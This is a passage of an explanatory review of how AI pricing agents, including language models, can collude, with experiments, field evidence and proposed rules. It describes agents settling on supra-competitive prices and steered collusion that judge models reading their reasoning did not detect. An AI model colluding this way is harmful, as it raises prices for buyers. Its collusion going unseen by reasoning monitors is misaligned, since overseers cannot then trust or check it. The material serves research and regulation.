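| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 | 0.81 |
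| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 | 0.96 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.98 |

The same market and instructions produced very different results depending on the model. Mixing models had no consistent effect on the collusion index. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73, while a market with both Claude and DeepSeek sellers scored 0.33, below the average of the markets that used only one of the two models.

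Much of this comes from the opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50, both far above the joint-monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices, so they usually settled at higher prices. DeepSeek kept cutting its price during the decline, which brought Claude's price down too.

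One unstable model was usually enough to keep prices from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. The GPT sellers moved a little towards their rivals' prices every round, and the rivals responded, so prices kept changing.

The evidence on particular mixtures is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixing effects remained significant in Lee's main test, though the effect in the market with one seller of each model remained significant in another test. The market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers had an index of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten.

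### Why the leader earns least

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned the least of the three models that could sustain high prices.

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller would earn 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. The Gemini sellers could earn 0.178 each by matching the lower price, as long as DeepSeek did not cut again. But after round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. DeepSeek could therefore keep its small discount and profit from Gemini's higher price, much like a firm outside a cartel.

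GPT lost money to its partners for another reason. Its average price was close to theirs, but GPT tended to price too high just after a partner cut its price and too low just after a partner raised it.

Because Gemini and Claude rarely responded to undercutting, retaliation probably didn't keep prices up in their markets. Prices may have stayed high because few sellers tried lowering them.

### Does variety protect buyers?

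Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce it. They disagree partly because Keppo and colleagues mostly changed the agents' goals, data or type of algorithm, while Lee changed only the language model. When Keppo and colleagues also changed only the model, by pairing a large one with a small one, the price barely fell.

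The studies also had different baselines. Keppo and colleagues' two identical agents already had an index of about 0.91, so a change could hardly make them more collusive. Lee's single-model markets ranged from −0.15 to 0.79, so mixing models could move them either way. The number of sellers matters too, because no seller faces a copy of itself in a two-seller market with different models, but every seller does in Lee's markets with two models. Lee's only market in which every seller used a different model was also the only one significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

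Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model, while Lee kept reasoning to a minimum. Two other experiments suggest that reasoning matters. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models wrote pricing rules for sellers, and GLM-5 with reasoning switched on produced the highest prices. Most of the models chose rules that open with a high price and then largely copy the rival. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine models in a two-seller market, on a scale where negative scores mean destructive competition. A compressed version of Qwen-2.5 32B scored −1.13. DeepSeek trained Qwen-2.5 32B to reason, and Keppo and colleagues used the resulting model as their agent. The instructions differed between the studies, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the different results. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Lee's models, scored 0.72 with one instruction text and 0.02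 with another, so we can't treat collusion as a fixed property of a model.

The largest difference between the studies is that Keppo and colleagues report prices, while Lee's conclusion about mixing is based on profits. Averaging Lee's results by the number of different models in the market shows more clearly what buyers pay.

| Different models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Customers' surplus |
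|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.08 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Two | 1.77 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Buyers did better when sellers used a wider variety of models, even though the index hardly changed between one model and two. The index didn't reflect the improvement because sellers in some single-model markets charged so much that they reduced their own profit. However, much of the gain comes from GPT, whose prices were extremely high when it competed only with itself. Without the GPT markets, the average price falls only from 1.90 with one model to 1.82 with two.

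The same problem appears in Keppo and colleagues' smaller test with GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the price to 2.00. This helped buyers, but the collusion index rose from 0.14 to 0.97, assuming both sellers charged the average price, because the new price was closer to the one that maximises their joint profit.

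Differences in goals and data have therefore lowered prices more reliably than differences in models. Using four models instead of one may help buyers considerably, but only one of Lee's combinations tests this. Using models from two vendors instead of one does not guarantee lower prices, since the market that paired Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all.

### More capable models act more alike

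Lee's cheap models behaved very differently from one another, but better models may behave more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

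Pairs of more capable models were more alike. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference on its own.

If the models' remaining trades were independent, they would cancel out in a large group. With an average correlation of c, the variance of the group's average is

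variance of one model × [c + (1 − c) ÷ number of models]

which never falls below c times the variance of one model. Ross and colleagues put the variance of one model at 0.021 and the minimum at 0.010. Ten such models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

The statistics are less certain than they look because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three pairs shared a company and the test could easily have missed an effect. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models even if they had the same inclinations.

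Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. All the language-model traders in a given simulation used the same model, so the simulations could not test whether mixing models helps. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language-model traders took part, the more closely the price followed the value. Acting alike helped because they were all correcting the same pricing error.

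The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made all the trades, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

### Acting alike without acting together

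The traders in this simulation only needed to believe the same false comments to push the price the wrong way, and didn't need to expect a response from each other. Sellers can likewise charge similar prices for reasons unrelated to each other's behaviour. Two competing petrol stations both charge more when oil becomes more expensive, and two copies of a program in the logit market could both charge the competitive price forever.

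Correlation can still hurt buyers. Suppose two logit sellers each choose a price of 1.47 or 1.93 at random in every round, with equal probability. If they choose independently, customers can often buy from a cheaper seller, and their surplus averages 0.56. If both always choose the same price, the surplus falls to 0.52 and each seller's profit rises from 0.26 to 0.28, even though the average price is the same and neither seller responds to the other. Customers lose about a tenth of what they would lose under a full cartel.

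The problem can be worse when firms set a different price for each customer. If two firms each overestimate what a customer will pay 20% of the time, both will overcharge the same customer 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors are identical. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, find that more correlation makes consumers worse off. They also find that firms have more reason to give up some accuracy for correlation when customers are more sensitive to price. A firm that deliberately chose a less accurate program because its rivals used it would be coordinating, even if the program took no account of them.

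Similar software can also hinder collusion. Two sellers might want to take one town each, but two copies of a program that picks a town at random will pick the same one half the time. *The Symmetry Trap* shows that identical learning agents with the same starting point cannot learn to choose differently, even though they would do better if they did. The firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment had different costs, which gave each a reason to keep a different product.

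Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, can help show whether sellers are responding to each other or merely acting alike. If the rival doesn't change its price, the two sellers probably only share the same inclinations. If it does, it may be retaliating or just competing normally.

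## What pricing software has done in real markets

Economists who study real markets compare prices before and after sellers start using pricing software, because they can rarely force a seller to cut its price. They usually don't know what the software does, and sometimes don't know which sellers use it.

Prices can rise for four reasons after sellers adopt pricing software. The software may help rivals coordinate, in which case prices should rise where all of them use it. A fast program may discourage slower rivals from cutting their prices, which can raise prices even if only one seller in the market uses it. Rivals may follow advice from the same supplier. The software may also forecast demand and costs better, which should benefit even a seller without rivals.

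The main field studies rely on data from before firms began to hand pricing to language models, so they are evidence about earlier software.

### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to the authorities within a minute, and websites and apps then publish it. This helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets stations monitor each other's prices almost perfectly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied these prices at about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They calculated each station's margin by subtracting taxes and the nearest wholesale price from its average weekday price.

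The researchers didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from behaviour. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. This gave them 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017, when a trade magazine reported that such software had become available. On average, price changes rose from six a day to nine at stations where they jumped, and response time fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations where it dropped.

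Stations that adopted pricing software were in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations, so comparing the two groups directly could be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand can make adoption more likely by training its operators and subsidising their equipment, which has little to do with any one station's local market.

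The table shows their estimates. The intervals follow from the reported standard errors.

| Station or market | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopter with rivals in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station postcode, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station postcode, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

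In two-station postcodes without software, the average margin was 8.4 cents, so margins rose by about 38% when both stations adopted it. The price drivers paid rose by only 4 cents, or 3%. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), also covers markets with three stations and finds that margins increase only if all three adopt. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the two-station increase at almost 40%, while the description of Ershov's webinar for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, puts it at 30%. The estimate is too imprecise for that difference to matter.

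If better forecasting explained the higher margins, stations without rivals should have gained too. The first two rows are weaker evidence against this explanation than they look, because a gain of 0.9 cents lies well within the interval for stations without rivals. The two-station markets are more convincing, since better forecasting should raise a station's margin even if its rival doesn't buy the software.

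Margins took time to rise. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted the software, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that, though only the last figure is clearly different from zero. If the programs had merely failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high at first and then fallen. Assad and colleagues think the delay fits programs that gradually learn to collude, but human cartels have also taken years to raise prices. Managers who slowly realised that price cuts were no longer profitable could also have produced the delay.

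The stations' behaviour suggests why price cuts stopped being profitable. When both stations had adopted the software, they were 18 percentage points more likely to match each other's price cuts within five minutes, but no more likely to match increases. Without software, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its rival on about one day in ten. With software at both stations, it almost never did. Assad and colleagues used response speed as one of the signs to identify adopters, so their method partly explains the faster matching, but not the difference between cuts and increases.

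The weakest part of the study is that nobody confirmed which stations had the software. The trade magazine named a Danish supplier, a2i Systems, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, its stations could look like adopters, and predicting adoption from the brand wouldn't correct the mistake. The later version still infers adoption, using four signs that include responses to oil prices and local weather. The largest estimate also depends on few places, because both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes.

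### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Pricing software lowered prices on Amazon at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) follows sellers before and after they began to use repricing tools. Their prices fell by 16.93%, and market prices by 9.67%.

The companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two programs each undercut the other by 10 cents until they reach a floor of 15 dollars, where they stay. If one program then jumps to 25 dollars, the other's rule raises its price to 24.90, even though nobody designed it to cooperate, and the two start to undercut each other again. If the price falls evenly from 25 to 15 dollars between resets, customers pay about 20 dollars on average instead of 15.

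Resetting worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. Rivals' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4%. A 9.67% drop followed by an 11.4% rise would leave a price 0.6% above where it started. The two estimates come from different events, so they may not apply to the same products, but resetting could cancel much of what customers gain from undercutting.

In Musolff's model, sellers choose a simple rule and leave it running, and the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Since the price keeps falling between resets, the peak must be above the monopoly price. Cycles were rare in the data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricing tool.

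A seller may start using such a tool because it already plans to cut prices, in which case the initial drop would overstate the tool's effect. It may also reset its price when demand is rising and rivals would have raised theirs anyway. The regular pattern of jumps and undercutting is harder to explain by sellers forecasting demand, because demand is unlikely to follow the same cycle. People designed the resetting to raise prices, so these results don't settle what learning programs would discover on their own.

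### When one seller reprices faster

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in the category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

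Brown and MacKay attribute this to commitment. Slower rivals can see that a fast program will respond to any price cut before they can profit from it, so they have less reason to cut prices, even if they care only about this week's profit.

The two-seller logit market shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the slow seller sets one price for the week and the fast seller's program responds almost immediately. The slow seller knows the program's rule, so it chooses the price that will earn it the most.

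| Fast seller's rule | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both set prices at the same time) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Charge the most profitable reply | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Always charge 0.10 less | 1.97 | 1.87 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Always charge 0.20 less | 2.01 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| None (joint-monopoly prices) | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

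In the second row, the slow seller could cut its price from 1.64 to 1.50. It would earn 0.25 if its rival stayed at 1.54, but the rival's program would respond by charging 1.49, and the slow seller would earn only 0.23. It does better by staying at 1.64. Customers lose a little over a quarter of what they would lose under a full cartel, although neither seller has punished the other or sacrificed profit to keep prices up.

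A rule that always undercuts raises prices further, even though it looks more aggressive. The slow seller can't win customers by charging less, because its rival's price always falls by the same amount, so it prices almost like a monopolist. Brown and MacKay give a similar example in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* A program that always charges 3 dollars less might raise a competitive price of 15 dollars to 20 dollars at the slow retailer and 17 at the fast one.

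The slow seller also has a reason not to buy faster software. If both sellers could reprice at any moment and each just charged its best reply to the other's price, prices would return to 1.47. Brown and MacKay find that sellers who can choose their speed prefer one that differs from their rivals'. They also show that if every seller's program responds to rivals' prices, simple rules can support prices as high as a cartel's without a scheme of rewards and punishments.

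It is less certain how much commitment raised the price of allergy medicine. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers and simulated what would happen if they all set prices at the same time. Compared with that simulation, the existing pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%. These effects are estimates from the model, since nobody observed the retailers switch between the two ways of setting prices. The retailers may also differ in their costs, delivery and customers, any of which could explain part of the price gaps.

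The German study partly tests this theory, because commitment should raise margins even if only one of two stations adopts the software. Margins didn't rise where only one adopted, so Assad and colleagues conclude that the theory doesn't fit petrol stations. However, stations there already responded to each other in about an hour, so a faster program probably gave them much less advantage than it would give a retailer whose rivals wait until Sunday to respond.

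*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a later theoretical paper, considers a fast seller that commits to a pricing rule for many rounds. The seller's owner chooses the most profitable rule, given that the rival will act in its own interest. The fast seller can then earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, as it does with the two fixed discounts in the table, and customers can be worse off than under a full cartel. In simulations, a rival that learned its prices by trial and error quickly reached the same outcome.

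The slow seller will set such a high price only if it expects the owner of the fast program to keep the rule. But at a discount of 0.20, the owner could raise its profit from 0.42 to 0.44 by cutting its price to about 1.69 before the slow seller could reprice.

### Software that sets rents

Forecasting and coordination are particularly hard to tell apart in rental housing. Software that forecasts strong demand may recommend that a landlord charge higher rent and accept some empty apartments, which is also what landlords would do if they coordinated.

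*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) matches hand-collected records of which American property managers adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy in apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. During booms, adopters raised rents and had more empty apartments than other landlords. During slumps, they lowered rents and filled more apartments. The rent cuts during slumps support the explanation that the software improves forecasting, which would benefit even a landlord with no rivals. Coordination alone gives landlords no reason to charge less than their competitors.

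To test for coordination as well, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between buildings and used this to compare two sets of rents: what landlords would charge if each maximised only its own profit, and what they would charge if users of the same software also counted each other's profits. The coordination model fit the data better, and they estimated that coordination raised rents by about 25 dollars a month per apartment. Software can therefore both improve forecasting and weaken competition.

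The result depends on how well the model captures renters' choices. If tenants are less willing to move than the model assumes, landlords acting alone would also charge high rents. This study still has an advantage over the petrol study because the software supplier is known, whereas nobody could tell whether two adopters in the petrol study used the same program. In more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a supplier of rental software, plaintiffs have made the stronger claim that landlords used shared software to coordinate.

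### Prices and advertising bids

Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising, and the cost of the ads affects their prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, find that learning programs can coordinate on lower bids. This reduces the advertising cost of each sale, so sellers can charge less and still earn more. In the paper's simulations, coordination lowers prices below the competitive level when shoppers compare few products and raises them above it when shoppers compare many.

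Shoppers on Amazon typically look at just 15 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Zhao and Berman find a pattern in Amazon data that fits their theory, but they didn't observe which sellers used algorithms. They inferred it from how closely prices moved together (Zhao's slides). Sellers with the same costs could look like algorithm users by this measure, so the Amazon data are weaker evidence than a comparison of prices before and after adoption would be.

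### Which explanation fits which market

The four main studies favour different explanations, partly because they could test different things.

| Study | Coordination | Commitment | Shared software | Better forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, petrol | Good support | Possible if both programs match cuts | Unknown | Doesn't explain why both must adopt |
| Musolff, Amazon | Rivals follow resets | Good support | Not tested | Doesn't explain the cycles |
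| Brown and MacKay, medicines | Not needed | Fits the prices, size simulated | Not needed | Not separated from other differences |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, rents | Good support among users of the same software | Not tested | Observed | Good support |

Even the German evidence doesn't fully separate coordination from commitment. Brown and MacKay point out that both stations' programs might be committed to how they respond to each other's prices. If each program automatically matches the other's price cuts, neither owner gains by cutting, whether the programs learned to match or someone wrote the rule. The outcome for drivers is the same either way, and only the programs' code or training records could show which explanation is right.

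The effect of a single seller's software also differs between markets. It lowered prices on Amazon, left them unchanged at petrol stations and raised them in the simulation of online retailers. One possible reason is that the software gave sellers different abilities. Amazon sellers became able to undercut rivals all day, German stations gained only a little speed, and the fast retailers could respond to rivals who then could not react for a week. Applying any one of these estimates to pricing software in general would be a mistake.

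### Pricing by language models

No published field study appears to have measured how pricing by language models affects prices in a real market. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such pricing was too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Lee says there is substantial field evidence that algorithms raise prices, but the studies cited for this claim are of earlier software. Anthropic's Project Vend let Claude set prices in a small real shop, but one shop cannot show how competing agents affect each other.

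The methods used for petrol may not work as well for language models. A retailer that already reprices every hour could replace its old program with a language model and keep the same schedule, so no jump in the number of price changes would reveal the switch. Prices could also rise faster. Language-model agents in experiments reached high prices within 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one round an hour, whereas German margins took about a year to rise clearly. Researchers would therefore need adoption dates from the firms or their suppliers, and prices from the weeks before and after adoption.

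## Can rules make collusion unprofitable?

Sellers keep prices high when that is more profitable than undercutting rivals. Rules can make undercutting relatively more profitable by steering customers to cheaper sellers, making price cuts harder for rivals to notice, or penalising collusion. They can also require firms to use agents that compete.

### Sending customers to the cheapest seller

A marketplace decides which offers its customers see, so it can reward price cuts without proving that anyone colluded. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that reward price cuts, in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers.

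Suppose the platform in the four-seller logit market shows customers only the cheapest offer, and picks one at random when sellers tie for the lowest price. A seller that undercuts the others then takes the whole market, and sellers that compete earn nothing, as with identical goods. The patience threshold therefore rises from 0.56 to 0.75.

| What customers see | Sellers' behaviour | Price | Profit each | Customers' surplus |
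|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four offers | Compete | 1.33 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| All four offers | Collude | 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Only the cheapest | Compete | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only the cheapest | Collude | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Competition now brings the price down to 1.00, but customers are no better off than with four offers at 1.33, because many would have preferred a product they no longer see. If the sellers keep colluding, customers pay less than under an ordinary cartel but are even worse off. The sellers could easily keep colluding, since a firm that reprices daily is far more patient than a threshold of 0.75 requires.

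Johnson and colleagues' simulations suggest that an effective rule may have to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. For example, the platform could promise to display only the seller that undercuts the others, until that seller raises its price or a rival charges at least 0.30 less. The seller could then charge 1.29 and earn 0.27 a round indefinitely, because a rival would have to sell below cost to displace it. Its share of the cartel's profit is only 0.14 a round, so undercutting is more profitable however patient the seller is. At 1.29 the customers' surplus is 0.72, twice what they get from an ordinary cartel but less than under ordinary competition.

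However, a platform may not want lower prices. If it takes a percentage of sales, it earns about a sixth less from this market at a price of 1.33 than at 2.05, unless the lower price attracts customers from elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues find that steering rules can benefit both the platform and its customers, but a platform that gains from high prices has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

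### Limiting what rivals can see

Undercutting is also more attractive when rivals are slow to notice it. Idowu and colleagues describe two ways authorities have used this. Buyers can ask for sealed bids, so that a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others find out, though Stigler pointed out that publishing the bids afterwards helps the cartel identify the cheat. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made the companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because these announcements could signal their intentions to rivals.

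The main American case about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their prices. The data included signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The complaint also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

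In November 2025 the US Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage that sets different rules for running the software and for training it. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, and the settlement further limits the use of rents in training. RealPage may no longer survey landlords for confidential information or host discussions of pricing strategy based on such information.

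Other terms make it easier for landlords to ignore the recommendations. RealPage may not stop them from rejecting a recommended rent, and any landlord that wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must choose its own settings. If the software limits how fast rents can change, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months.

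The restrictions on data address Stigler's point that sellers catch a cheat more easily if they pool their records. A landlord cannot tell from a year-old lease that a rival has just started offering discounts. But the settlement still lets the software use rents that anyone can look up, and the German petrol stations and the language-model agents in the pricing experiments needed only public prices to respond to their rivals.

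RealPage has to follow these terms while the court decides whether to approve them. The government considered eight public comments and still supports the settlement (Federal Register, *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments*, 2026). One critic was a group that favours stronger enforcement (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July, still refers to approval of the RealPage settlement as a future event. Willow Bridge may not use pricing software trained on other owners' confidential data unless the software meets the RealPage terms.

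The states are pursuing their own claims and have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes those claims irrelevant (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Nine state attorneys general settled with another landlord, LivCor, for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In a separate case in Tennessee, a judge gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026).

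### Making the penalty exceed the gain

A firm that cares only about money will collude if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. To deter it, a rule must therefore satisfy

chance of detection × penalty > gain from colluding

or, equivalently, penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection. If the chance is 15%, the penalty must be more than 6.7 times the gain. A firm that expects to make 10 million dollars would be deterred only by a penalty of over 67 million.

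The penalty needed depends heavily on whether the 15% refers to the whole life of the cartel or to each year. A cartel with a 15% chance of detection each year has a 56% chance of being caught within five years, roughly the average life that Levenstein and Suslow found. The penalty then needs to be only 1.8 times the total gain.

The renters' settlements total 360 million dollars. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated an overcharge of 25 dollars a month per apartment, so the settlements equal one year's overcharge on 1.2 million apartments. If the landlords had overcharged more apartments than that, or the same number for longer, they would have profited even after paying the settlements.

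The form of the penalty also affects prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises a model by Harrington in which damages lower the price that an established cartel eventually charges, while a fixed fine leaves it unchanged. A fixed fine can deter firms from forming a cartel, but because it is the same whether the overcharge is large or small, it gives an existing cartel no reason to moderate its price.

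Even large damages may have little effect if detection is unlikely. Suppose the four logit sellers have a 15% chance of being caught. If caught, they must pay their customers three times the overcharge, the multiple that private plaintiffs can claim under US federal antitrust law. Expected damages are then 45% of the overcharge. The sellers' most profitable joint price falls only from 2.05 to 2.00, and each still earns 0.14 after expected damages, compared with 0.08 under competition. Damages would have to be about six and a half times the overcharge to remove the gain.

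Authorities can also penalise the people responsible. Idowu and colleagues note that the former chief executives of Bingo and Aussie Skips were personally fined and banned from managing companies for five years. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only through its instructions, its training or the results it sees. Chica and colleagues studied competing platforms run by Q-learning programs and found that a large enough penalty for charging above the market average almost eliminated collusion.

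### Immunity for the first to confess

Under leniency programmes, the first member to report a cartel escapes punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

Suppose two firms each face a fine of 30 million dollars and have a 15% chance of being caught if both stay silent. The expected fine is 4.5 million each, which a firm may accept for years of high profits. But if it suspects that its rival is about to confess, it can expect to pay the full 30 million if it stays silent and nothing if it confesses first. Leniency for the first firm to confess therefore works best against cartels whose members distrust each other. It also makes undercutting more rewarding, because a firm leaving the cartel can protect itself by reporting it.

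Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI agents. A platform would waive the penalty for the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records, and would reduce it for those that reported later. The platform could also deploy agents whose only job is to find and report collusion.

Leniency for agents that report collusion could work well when agents exchange messages about prices, because the messages are evidence and the agents may be willing to share them. In Cahyono's pilot with an auditor, the agents told the truth about their partners every time. Idowu and colleagues think leniency would be particularly effective against tacit collusion, but this seems doubtful, because two agents that settled on a high price by watching each other have no agreement to disclose, and the platform already has their prices. A firm would also have little reason to deploy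 an agent that might report it, unless the platform required one. And if a report alone could get a rival suspended, agents could profit from false reports.

### Warnings, charges and new competitors

Garra compared three ways of restraining language-model sellers, using Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and both of their instruction texts, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4. The first added a warning to the instructions that the market was being monitored. The second used a regulator's formula to deduct expected damages from each seller's profit, with larger deductions when prices were higher and the overcharging had gone on for longer. The agents saw only their reduced profit, not the formula. The third added a new seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

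| Condition | Average price, text that stresses profit | Average price, text that mentions undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| New seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

With the text that stresses profit, the warning removed more than half of the markup over the competitive price, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. Expected damages removed most of the remaining markup. The new seller had the largest effect, even though it did not try to undercut the others. That effect combines any disruption of the first two sellers' coordination with the ordinary effect of a third competitor. Prices also ended below the competitive level, which Garra does not consider an ideal target.

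Changing the instruction text lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages did. Without any intervention, sellers with the text that mentions undercutting charged 0.33 less than sellers with the other text. Each condition had only seven runs, so the small differences are uncertain. Still, the wording a firm chooses for ordinary business reasons may matter more than a warning added afterwards.

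The damages worked under conditions that a real regulator could not easily reproduce. The formula used the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which nobody knows in a real market. It also charged the agents in every round, so they saw lower profits soon after they raised prices. A real fine usually arrives years later, too late for an agent that sees only the last 100 rounds to learn from it. The firm would instead have to account for the expected fine when it chose or instructed the agent.

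Letting a language model set the fines was less successful. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a "warden" built on the same small model as the sellers could fine them. The collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a drop well within the margin of error. The fines took a few percent of the sellers' profit.

*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, found a larger benefit from outside enforcement in a Cournot market. It compared a prohibition written into the agents' instructions with published rules that a separate program enforced with sanctions. The prohibition produced no reliable improvement. Enforcement reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, though the agents' profits stayed above the competitive level.

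Telling agents not to collude has therefore been unreliable in these experiments, as it was in the earlier ones where agents given that instruction charged even more. A firm should not be able to defend itself just by showing that it told its agent to compete. Outside enforcement has worked better when penalties followed a fixed rule than when a weak model decided them, although the markets and models also differed.

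### Testing agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that AI agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The argument for testing behaviour instead of reading the agents' explanations rests on an experiment with a model's internal activity. The researchers compared the model's activity in the 50 rounds after which expected profits rose most with its activity in the 50 after which they fell most. They used the difference to push the model towards collusion or competition while it was reasoning.

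The agents' collusion index was 0.01 at one setting, where they charged 1.49 on average, and 0.78 at the opposite setting. Yet when a language model read the agents' reasoning, its estimate of the likelihood that they were colluding stayed between 32% and 34%. None of the seven models used as judges reliably detected the change.

The same experiment shows that an agent can be made to compete. The adjustment also worked with three sellers, with different price scales, and in all but the smallest models of another family. It worked less well when only some sellers used it.

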